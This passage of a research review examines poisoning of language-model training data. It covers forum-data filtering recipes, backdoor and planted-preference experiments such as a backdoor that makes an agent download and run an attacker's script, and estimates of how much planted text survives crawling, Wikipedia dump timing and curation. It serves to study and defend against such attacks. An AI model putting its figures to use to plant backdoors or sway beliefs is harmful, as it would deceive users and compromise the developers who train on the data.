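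*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a newer model trained in Munich on about 27 trillion tokens, including text that its developers paid for. Its web text came mostly from collections that Nvidia, the chip maker, had already sorted into quality tiers. The team repeated the best tiers and left out the large "medium" ones. The model's largest source of code was a collection of crawled pages such as tutorials, blog posts and question-and-answer threads. The team used this collection three times, so it made up about 5.6% of the tokens in the first and longest training phase. Question-site text was therefore sampled more heavily in this model, as part of a crawled collection chosen for its code.

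The paid source is Genios, a German press and business archive, which makes up 1.3% of the same phase, or about 300 billion tokens. The team reserved the next phase for its highest-value text, and its list of German sources for that phase doesn't include Genios, so it didn't treat payment as a sign of top quality. Genios is also a poor comparison for a Reddit feed, because strangers can't easily add text to a press archive.

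| Recipe | Forum and question-site text | Crawled text | Sampling of forum text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Karma of at least 3 on Reddit posts decides which linked pages to collect | Only the linked pages | Not a separate source |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Pages linked from Reddit are part of the reference text | Classifier favours pages like the reference text | Linked pages are about 4% of tokens, 22% of the mix |
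| The Pile (2020) | Top three Stack Exchange answers with at least three upvotes | Classifier favours pages like those linked from Reddit | Stack Exchange gets two passes, the crawl one |
| LLaMA (2023) | 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, answers in order of score | Deduplication, language sorting, likeness to Wikipedia | About 2% of the mix, no extra repetition |
| Dolma (2024) | Reddit: length, votes, deletions, blocked subreddits, hateful and sexual content, duplicates | Language, form, hateful and sexual content, duplicates | About 3% of tokens |
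| OLMo 2 (2025) | Stack Exchange archive in question-and-answer format | Classifiers, one with Reddit answers as good examples | Up to 0.7% of late-stage candidate mixes |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Reddit posts rewritten as flashcards, late stage only | Blocklist, form, language, duplicates, classifier with Reddit answers as good examples | 5.9% of the late stage |
| Soofi S (2026) | Question-and-answer threads among crawled pages with code | Nvidia's quality tiers, "medium" tier left out | Pages with code used three times |

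### Checks for planted text

None of the steps in the table is designed to find planted text, though some may catch it by accident. Ettinger and colleagues used a blocklist and spam phrases to remove crude advertising, and they also dropped academic documents in which spam or search-optimisation keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. *Dolma* excludes Reddit posts that moderators had removed, and those moderators may have recognised some marketers. Crawled pages from an unmoderated site have no such signal, so forum text may be slightly better protected than the rest of the web in this respect.

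Developers do search carefully for one kind of unwanted text, questions from the tests they later use to grade their models. Li and colleagues released tools for finding these questions, Ettinger and colleagues developed a new method for removing them, and the Soofi S team disclosed that some had ended up in the training data. Test questions are easy to search for because developers have copies of them, but nobody has a list of planted washer recommendations, and a search for Tarnbrook would also return posts by honest customers.

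Quality filters can't fill this gap, because they don't check whether a text is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that some website owners use to feed faulty material to AI crawlers. About two-thirds of the code from one such tool had invented facts or faulty logic, and a public filter passed the tool's code almost as often as real code. The researchers conclude that curation selects documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct. Graf and colleagues found that Olmo 3's web filters treated pages with simulated planted comments much like pages with ordinary comments.

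*Dolma* objects to the term "quality filter" because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological", and it warns that the collection is too large for anyone to read through and see what is in it.

### What closed developers disclose

The companies with the largest data licences say much less. In 2024 *Dolma* noted that the makers of models such as GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training text, not even its size. Li and colleagues complained that the documentation for Llama, Mistral and Gemma describes the training text only in general terms.

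Documents that accompanied later models name more kinds of source. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), a report on the model's testing and safety, lists public internet text, information obtained through third-party partnerships, and material from users and paid trainers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) mentions non-public data from third parties. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) is the most explicit, because it lists commercially licensed data separately from crawled data.

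All three cards mention filtering in a sentence or two. Google's lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, for example, and Anthropic's lists deduplication and classification. None lists filters by source, so a reader can't tell whether a Reddit post from the licensed feed goes through the same classifier as a crawled page, or through any classifier.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template, developers list the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most crawled text, and state whether they have licensed content commercially. They also describe what they did to respect copyright and remove illegal content. They don't have to describe the quality filters on each source or any check for planted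 text. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so even this limited information will come late for many of the models people have used since the Reddit deals began.

### Would a buyer check paid text more closely?

Open recipes show how developers handle forum text from crawls and bulk archives. A licensed feed could be treated differently, and there are reasons to expect stricter filtering. The buyer has paid for the text and has a contact at the platform. The text also arrives in one consistent format, with details that a crawl lacks, so a single rule works on every post.

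The open recipes partly support this view. Developers tend to write special rules for a source they handle separately, as *Dolma* did for Reddit. Ettinger and colleagues went further with the academic documents they collected with their own crawler. They used people to work out which types of document should never have been public, then had language models look for personal information on each document's first page and judge its type from the first 5,000 characters. Together with their other filters, this cut 238 million documents to 108 million. Little of this would have been practical for the whole web.

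But the extra care in these examples went into privacy, length and format, and sources with good reputations got less scrutiny. Olmo 3 applied little more than a length rule to Wikipedia, and *Dolma* used a ready-made collection of about 40 million academic papers as it was. A buyer could filter a licensed feed heavily or lightly. It would probably filter Reddit posts, because the site is known for quarrels and jokes, and treat a newspaper archive more like Wikipedia.

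The classifier's apparent bias against news gives developers a practical reason to exempt publishers from filtering. If a developer pays for a newspaper's articles and its usual filter then discards most of them, the easiest remedy is to switch the filter off for that source. This would do little harm as long as the paper's own staff write everything in the feed. The risk comes from reader comments, sponsored articles and outside contributions, if both the licence and the exemption cover them.

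The open recipes are also a limited guide to how a live feed is filtered, because votes and removals take time. *Dolma*'s vote rule was applied to an archive going back to 2005, where most votes and removals had already happened. On a live feed, the same rule would reject nearly every new comment, honest or not.

Paying for a text can also reduce the number of people who check it. The Soofi S team listed every source with its size and how often it was repeated, and anyone can rebuild and search about 99% of the mixture. For Genios, the team could release only totals and statistics, because the licence doesn't let it pass on the articles. Outsiders don't have even the totals for Reddit's feed.

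## Experiments on how much planted text changes a model

Once a planted post has passed the filters, its effect depends partly on how much other planted text reaches the same model. To measure this, researchers add a known amount of planted text to ordinary training text, train a model on it from scratch and compare it with one trained on clean text. Training from scratch is expensive, so the models are much smaller than commercial ones, with 65 million (65M) to 13 billion (13B) parameters, also called weights.

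### Poison as a share of the training text

Zhang and colleagues ran the first of these experiments that followed poison from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They trained models of 604M to 7B parameters on 100 billion tokens each, usually with one token in a thousand poisoned, or 100 million tokens. They then put each model through fine-tuning and preference training, the first two steps of post-training.

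The experiments used four kinds of poisoned text. Three were backdoors meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was meant to change the model's beliefs, and covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. All but the harmful-requests backdoor still had a measurable effect after post-training. Some finished models wrote gibberish every time the trigger appeared in the prompt, and this backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, was poisoned.

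In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced the same low share of tokens in The Pile, 0.001%, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, though they did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. The team also found that a little over a quarter of The Pile's medical content came from sources without human moderation, such as Common Crawl, and the rest from moderated ones such as PubMed, an archive of medical research. This comparison shows where an attacker could most easily add text, but it doesn't test whether poison from one kind of source works better than poison from the other.

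Both studies measure planted text as a share of the training text. If changing a model takes a fixed share, attackers must plant more text whenever developers train on more data. One token in a thousand of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 118 million forum comments of 50 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check whether the required share stays the same as the training data grows, because they trained every model on the same amount of text.

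### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the full account of the experiments that Anthropic summarised and ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text.

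The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. This made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, with different random starting points, for a total of 72. Each poisoned document contained an extract of normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, they compared its output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

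With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. The attack worked just as well on the 13B model even though the share was about twenty times smaller.

Anthropic's training curves show the gibberish starting after the 7B and 13B models had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600M model needed roughly 150 to 250. Over this range, the larger models learned the backdoor from slightly fewer examples. The curves largely make up for the experiment testing only three quantities of poisoned documents, since the headline result would look the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240.

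If the number of planted documents needed really is constant, a bigger training set doesn't protect a model, and it gives an attacker more places to post without requiring more text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The trigger probably matters too, because it appears almost nowhere in normal writing, so adding clean text doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently.

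### A second backdoor, and its decay

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9B parameters, saved halfway through its original run, instead of starting from scratch. They mixed in poison at rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whatever the rate.

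In one test, though, that number was about 4,100, not 250. The switch worked reliably after four batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned. The researchers found that poison is less efficient when tightly packed, and suspect that a model needs to train on it in a certain number of separate steps. The constant number needed seems to depend on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread out.

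The researchers then continued training on clean text alone, and the backdoor slowly faded. Its success rate started close to 100% and fell over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They had only three such runs to compare, so they didn't claim a general rule. In another test, they added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training. Over the remaining thousand or so clean steps, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. They didn't measure decay for the gibberish backdoor.

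### Documents or tokens?

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. Forum comments are usually much shorter. Graf and colleagues, who use 250 as the number of poisoned pages an attacker would need, simulated comments that average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or about 3% of the total in Souly and colleagues' documents.

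250 comments might be enough if the number of documents matters, but if the number of tokens matters, an attacker would need 8,400 comments of 50 tokens each to reach 420,000. The table also includes a comment of 125 tokens, about the shortest that *Dolma*'s 500-character minimum would allow.

| Length of each planted text | Tokens in 250 of them | Number needed for 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
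| 50 tokens | 12,500 | 8,400 |
| 125 tokens | 31,250 | 3,360 |
| 1,680 tokens | 420,000 | 250 |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because the true threshold lies somewhere between 100 documents, which failed, and 250, which worked. That is 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, so as few as 3,360 comments of 50 tokens might be enough. The token count is also uncertain. The published recipe combines up to 1,000 characters of normal text with 400 to 900 random tokens, which should give documents of about 800 tokens. The higher average of 1,680 may come from counting with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

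The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their total length matters, because all the documents followed the same recipe and doubling their number also doubled the tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training data could make the page bigger, which assumes that volume matters. Souly and colleagues' idea about separate training steps suggests that the number of documents matters instead. A very long page would be learned in a few steps, while 250 short comments scattered through the data would fall into about 250 different ones. Someone could test this by keeping the number of poisoned tokens fixed and splitting them into documents of different lengths.

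For Tarnbrook's marketing department, the difference is between an afternoon's work and a campaign that moderators would have many chances to notice. But Tarnbrook's aim is belief manipulation, which calls for a different experiment.

### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues tested whether text that looks like online comments can manipulate a model's beliefs. They trained five models, with 65M to 1.3B parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations.

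Each model's score was the share of answer pairs in which it assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's chosen company. The two answers in a pair were identical except that the company names were swapped, so a model with no preference should score about 50%. The clean 1.3B model scored 52.5%. The poisoned version scored 63.7% at the lowest dose and 71.5% at the highest, a shift of 11 to 19 points.

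Fine-tuning removed most of the shift. The 1.3B models were 2.3 to 3.3 points above a clean model that had gone through the same fine-tuning. At the highest dose, the 65M model kept about 40% of its shift, but the two largest models kept less than 15%. The remaining shift may be partly noise, since the researchers used only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, and the 709M model had a smaller shift at the highest dose than at either lower dose.

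The effect of the poison also depended on its format. In the fine-tuned 1.3B model at the highest dose, text laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant left a shift of 2.6 points, and text with "Q:" and "A:" labels left a shift of 2.2 points. Plain text without labels, which looks most like an ordinary forum thread, left none (−0.3 points). Before fine-tuning, all three formats had worked about equally well.

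Planting a preference might take a fixed share of the training text, because the amount of clean text about Boeing and Airbus also grows with the training set. Graf and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but their figures allow a rough check. They used about 40 tokens per parameter, so the doses can be converted into numbers of planted tokens.

| Model | Share of poison | Planted tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
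|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 150M | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |

The 65M and 709M models saw nearly the same number of planted tokens and shifted by similar amounts, although the planted share of their training data differed tenfold. The other two models fit this pattern less well. Before fine-tuning, then, the amount of planted text predicts the shift at least as well as its share does. This gives some support for extending the constant-number result to preferences. After fine-tuning, the larger models keep less of the shift, and the pattern no longer holds.

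520,000 tokens is about 10,400 comments of 50 tokens each. Graf and colleagues wrote only 40 question-and-answer pairs for each run, so the model would have seen each one about 260 times. Deduplication would probably remove most such copies from real training text, so a company that wanted the same effect would have to write far more varied posts.

### Surviving post-training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't put their models through realistic post-training. In a smaller test, they trained the Pythia model poisoned with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, which cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. The test favoured the defence because the training data directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely.

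*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a harmful backdoor can last. The researchers trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls, which would effectively give the attacker control of the user's machine.

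With a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request, the 4B agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and the rate on a single try was 50.9%. The result barely changed between fine-tuning and the end of training. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, the rate over 32 tries was 10.5%. Poisoned agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

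The effect grew with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for preferences, with larger models losing more of them in fine-tuning. The two studies differ in nearly everything that could explain this, including the kind of behaviour, the poisoned text and the range of model sizes. One possible explanation is that clean conversations give a model many examples of fair comparison but none of how to respond to a trigger that never appears in them.

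The dose was also very large. Judging by the document counts Hu and colleagues give for their smaller doses, their poisoned texts averaged about 200 tokens, so 0.1% would be about half a million documents, which would be hard to post on a forum unnoticed.

### Later tests of the constant number

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs, across three model sizes and both triggers. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4B agent produced the command within 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts.

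This weakens the popular reading of Souly and colleagues, that 250 documents can poison any model, more than it weakens their actual claim, that the number needed for a given backdoor hardly changes with model size. The two tests also differ in ways that favour Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour and measured it after all of post-training, and their 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, less than an eighth of the total in the earlier test.

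Their other runs don't show whether the number is constant. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the command on 20.8% of prompts, while a 4B model trained on 100 billion did so on only 0.8%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that more clean text weakened the backdoor. But each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point, even at the full dose.

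*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the number of poisoned examples did not determine whether a model learned a backdoor. Qwen3-8B, an open model, was fine-tuned to answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone did not produce the backdoor, but adding clean examples did. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all were poisoned.

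Clean text can strengthen a backdoor as well as dilute it, perhaps because the model needs contrasting examples to learn when the trigger matters. Souly and colleagues' result can still hold, since a pretraining set always contains far more clean text than poison. Their fine-tuning tests are a closer comparison. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, and in each case between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the German backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. All of those mixtures contained plenty of clean examples.

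A saboteur who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text raises a model's perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative rise, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the share of poison, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Here the share is what counts, so a larger training set does protect the model if the amount of poison stays the same. Halder and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so their result is compatible with a constant number for those.

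### From the laboratory to a live platform

The largest model in any of these experiments saw 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on about 23 times as much, so applying the 250-document result even to an open model means extrapolating it over a range about as wide as the one Souly and colleagues tested. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds in larger models. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but say that checking this would take more computing power than they had. They also have not tested midtraining, the stage at which Olmo 3 used its Reddit flashcards.

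In all of these experiments, researchers put the poisoned text straight into the training data, usually at random positions, rather than posting it on a real platform. A real marketer's posts would be clustered in a few subreddits and mixed with replies from people who disagree, and moderators could delete them. The experiments don't measure how many such posts would reach the training data, but Graf and colleagues measured this for comments on web pages.

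## Measurements of how much planted text reaches a training set

The training experiments start with poison already in the data. Graf and colleagues also studied the steps before training, using a method called HALFLIFE that measures the three factors of the inclusion probability: whether a page accepts outside text, whether the crawl and text extraction capture that text, and whether curation keeps it.

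### Comments on web pages

To find out how many pages accept outside text, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl collection for the code of common comment systems, such as the one built into the blogging software WordPress. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

They then replaced real comments with planted questions and answers in stored copies of pages. The program that extracts text for Olmo 3's training data kept 71.9% of the planted comments and removed the rest along with menus and other clutter. Finally, they ran the extracted pages through Olmo 3's published web filters, which kept 5.5% of them. The table follows a hypothetical 100,000 crawled pages through the whole process.

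| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. Of the pages that kept their original comments, 7.2% passed the three filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues don't consider this difference significant.

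A planted comment that is already on a page has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of getting through. The 0.13% figure is lower mostly because it also counts pages without comments, where nobody can post anything.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 planted documents. Graf and colleagues use the overall figure to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into the training data. At 0.13%, it would take about 186,000 pages, only about 6,300 of which would have comments.

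They also note that 0.13% of crawled pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, 0.067%. That comparison assumes an attacker who posts on every page with comments, so it measures how much of the web outsiders can post on, not what one campaign could achieve.

### What the estimate leaves out

All of the injections were simulated. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on copies of WordPress that they ran themselves, to check that a comment would appear in the page's code and survive extraction. The study therefore did not test whether site owners or spam filters would delete planted text. The researchers also acknowledge that the real number of open pages may be smaller because of protections they couldn't see.

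The 3.4% also includes pages where visitors need an account to comment. In an appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages, or 23%, accepted comments from visitors without an account. If that share applied to the main estimate, and an attacker never registered anywhere, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03%. The appendix counts are hard to reconcile with the main scan, which implies about 6,200 comment pages. The appendix lists sixty times as many from half as many crawl files.

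The researchers also did not account for time. They added comments to pages that Common Crawl had already stored, but a real comment has to be on the page when a crawler next visits. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds a sample of 3 to 5 billion a month, so the crawler may not return to a given page for a long time.

Other omissions make the estimate too low for some developers. The English filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, presumably because many were in other languages. A developer building a multilingual model wouldn't apply that filter, and English pages are more likely than the average page to reach the training set. Graf and colleagues tested only one open recipe, and say that other pipelines, and the crawlers that large AI companies run themselves, may give different results.

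Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, in the style of Wikipedia, about 300 pages for each of four kinds of poison. Garbled text survived in 1.2% of the pages and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore looks more effective against backdoors that depend on strange text than against a recommendation for Tarnbrook's washers, which it would often preserve. The researchers didn't test the different kind of rewriting used to make Olmo 3's Reddit flashcards.

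### Advertisements

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but HALFLIFE got a very different result for them. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advert slots on 330,567 stored pages. The slots were for adverts that automated networks sell and place without the site owner approving each one. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

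The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, which does run the code. Most slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them held the advert in a separate frame whose content the surrounding page can't read. Only 5.6% had text in the page itself, and all of that text was Google's suggested topics or stray bits of code, with none from an advertiser.

The chance of capture is therefore close to zero, so the whole product is close to zero however many pages carry adverts. This doesn't apply to sponsored articles, which Graf and colleagues left out because the publisher chooses or approves them. A sponsored article is ordinary text on the page, and a publisher could include it in a licensed feed.

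### Adapting the formula to a licensed feed

Anyone with an account can post on a forum, so for a licensed feed the first factor becomes whether moderators leave the post up. Delivery by the platform takes the place of crawling and extraction:

P(included) = P(moderators leave the post up) × P(the platform delivers it) × P(curation keeps it)

Delivery is close to certain, so moderation and curation determine how much planted text reaches a training set. No study has measured either for Reddit's or Stack Overflow's paid feeds. A study of Wikipedia gives some idea of how the timing of a copy affects its contents, and a study of websites that feed junk to crawlers shows how filters treat text that is fluent but wrong.

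### Wikipedia and the timing of copies

Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time has little chance of getting into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could improve those odds by timing the edit. Developers usually get Wikipedia from its dumps. At the time of the study, Wikipedia began a new English dump on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. The researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes.

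To estimate how long bad edits last, the study also measured the time between an edit and the one that undid it, using edits from January 2021 to June 2022. About 32% of these reversals took more than an hour.

Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could get a bad edit into the copy of 6.5% of English articles. This is much lower than 32% because they used a strict test, counting an edit only if it was made before the earliest moment Wikipedia could have copied the article and was still there at the latest such moment. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

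Carlini and colleagues made no edits and told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing. They expect that limits on editing speed and bans would keep a real attacker well below these shares. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again.

The 6.5% figure is based on how Wikipedia made its dumps in 2022, and the procedure has changed since. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now lists the XML dumps as deprecated and puts a new kind of export first. Its engineers have been moving this work to a new data pipeline, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, their public task tracker. Another task there shows that they have also dropped the twice-monthly schedule for some of the database files. It is unclear whether an outsider could predict the new exports as well as the old ones.

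Wikimedia Enterprise sells a live feed that carries the latest version of an article every time somebody edits it, according to its *Data Model and Data Dictionary*. The feed sends more than a million events a day across all the projects it covers. With a continuous feed, an attacker no longer has to guess when the copying happens, because nearly every bad edit reaches the buyer. The correction also reaches the buyer, usually soon afterwards.

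What ends up in the training set then depends on which versions the buyer keeps. A buyer who stores every version keeps the bad edit permanently, while one who stores only the newest keeps it only if it freezes its training copy while the edit is still up. Suppose a bad edit lasts one hour before an editor repairs it, and the buyer freezes its copy at a random moment in a 30-day month. The chance of capturing the edit is then 1 in 720, or about 0.14%. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' study had better odds because the time of copying was predictable, whereas a private company has no reason to announce when it freezes its data.

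To help customers handle bad edits, Wikimedia Enterprise also supplies each version with details about the editor and an estimate of how likely it is that someone will undo the change. Buyers can use this estimate to decide whether to take an edit at once or wait for the next version, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*. How long bad versions last is "highly variable" and depends partly on the language edition and its editors, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized*.

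Planted text is harder to correct in a forum feed. Nobody overwrites the Tarnbrook answer with a better version, so it stays unless a moderator removes it. If a moderator does, the buyer may or may not get a notice.

### Junk text in Common Crawl

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues traced text from websites to a public training set. The text came from tools that some website owners use against AI crawlers. The Poison Fountain service writes new text or code with deliberate mistakes for each request. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages filled with word salad. The researchers also studied a similar maze that a blogger had built for their own site.

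To find places where the tools were running, they searched Reddit for public addresses that users had disclosed, and found eight. They then downloaded the pages that Common Crawl had stored from each address between January and June 2026. The pages from three of the eight addresses contained junk.

| Tool | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
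| The blogger's maze | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The 704 captures are about one page in 25 to 43 million, if Common Crawl collected 3 to 5 billion pages in each of the six months. All three addresses belong to the tools' own developers, so the table doesn't show whether junk from ordinary websites that use the tools gets in too. The count also excludes 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another tool, Iocaine, because no Reddit post in the study had disclosed them. Including them would make the total almost nine times as high.

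A page in Common Crawl may not reach a training set, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study of propaganda in AI training data, makes the same point. So Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb, a public training collection made from Common Crawl data up to June 2025. The 564 documents are too recent to be in FineWeb, but Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb made from two of the 2025 crawls, which held 36 of those pages, and found one of them. Its sentences are nonsense, but FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

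One junk page in 36, or 2.8%, got from a live website into a released training set. That is close to the 3.0% that passed when Zhang and colleagues ran the archived Nepenthes pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. One page is a very small sample, but it lets the simulation be compared with a real case, and HALFLIFE has no such check.

### Filters measure form, not truth

Nepenthes produces obvious nonsense, but Poison Fountain's output is harder to spot. One of its texts is a fluent report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. One of its code samples has two branches swapped, so it still runs but does the opposite of what it should in each case.

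Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three people checked a sample by hand. Of 164 code samples, 109 (66.5%) had at least one defect, such as faulty logic or a call to a function that doesn't exist. Of 158 text samples, 69.6% had at least one defect.

They then ran the tool's code through a reconstruction of the filters behind StarCoder2, an open family of models for writing code. 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub and 95.3% of code from The Stack, a collection that had already been through some selection. In the samples checked by hand, the filters barely changed the proportion of defective code, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% among the samples that passed. StarCoder2's developers took their training code from repositories rather than web pages, so this test shows what would happen if somebody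 uploaded Poison Fountain's code to a repository.

The results for ordinary text varied far more. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed three pipelines that developers have used for web text. The filters of DCLM-baseline, the collection by Li and colleagues, let through 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text. FineWeb's filters let through 13.0%, and those of C4, an older collection, let through 50.8%.

Most of the removals came from a rule about the form of words, which removed real technical manuals even more often, so the strict results don't mean that the filters found the errors. The DCLM-baseline pipeline also rejected 99.8% of a random sample of crawled pages. Its quality classifier, which was trained partly on Reddit answers, would on its own have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

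These filters judge the form of a document, so none of them could detect that the Fort Worth Astros don't exist. The researchers had six language models do the checking instead. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the human checkers scored 0.92 against each other.

The researchers didn't train any models on the junk, so their study doesn't show whether 564 documents, or any other number, would have affected a model.

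### A worked example for a licensed feed

In this example, the Tarnbrook answer is on a forum whose feed an AI developer buys. Every value is assumed, including 100% delivery.

The low, middle and high values for the chance that moderators leave the answer up are 10%, 50% and 90%. The low and middle values come from Carlini and colleagues' Wikipedia data. Editors had undone about half of the bad edits within five minutes, which gives the middle value, and 90% within a day, which gives the low value. Those percentages count only edits that somebody eventually undid, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. The high value is for an answer that looks too ordinary for anyone to report.

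The low, middle and high values for the chance that curation keeps the answer are 0.1%, 6% and 50%. The low and high values are roughly the strictest and most lenient results for Poison Fountain's text. The middle value comes from *Dolma*, whose filters kept at most about 6% of Reddit's posts and comments.

| | Curation keeps 0.1% (assumed) | Curation keeps 6% (assumed) | Curation keeps 50% (assumed) |
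|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators leave up 10% (assumed) | 0.01% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Moderators leave up 50% (assumed) | 0.05% | 3% | 25% |
| Moderators leave up 90% (assumed) | 0.09% | 5.4% | 45% |

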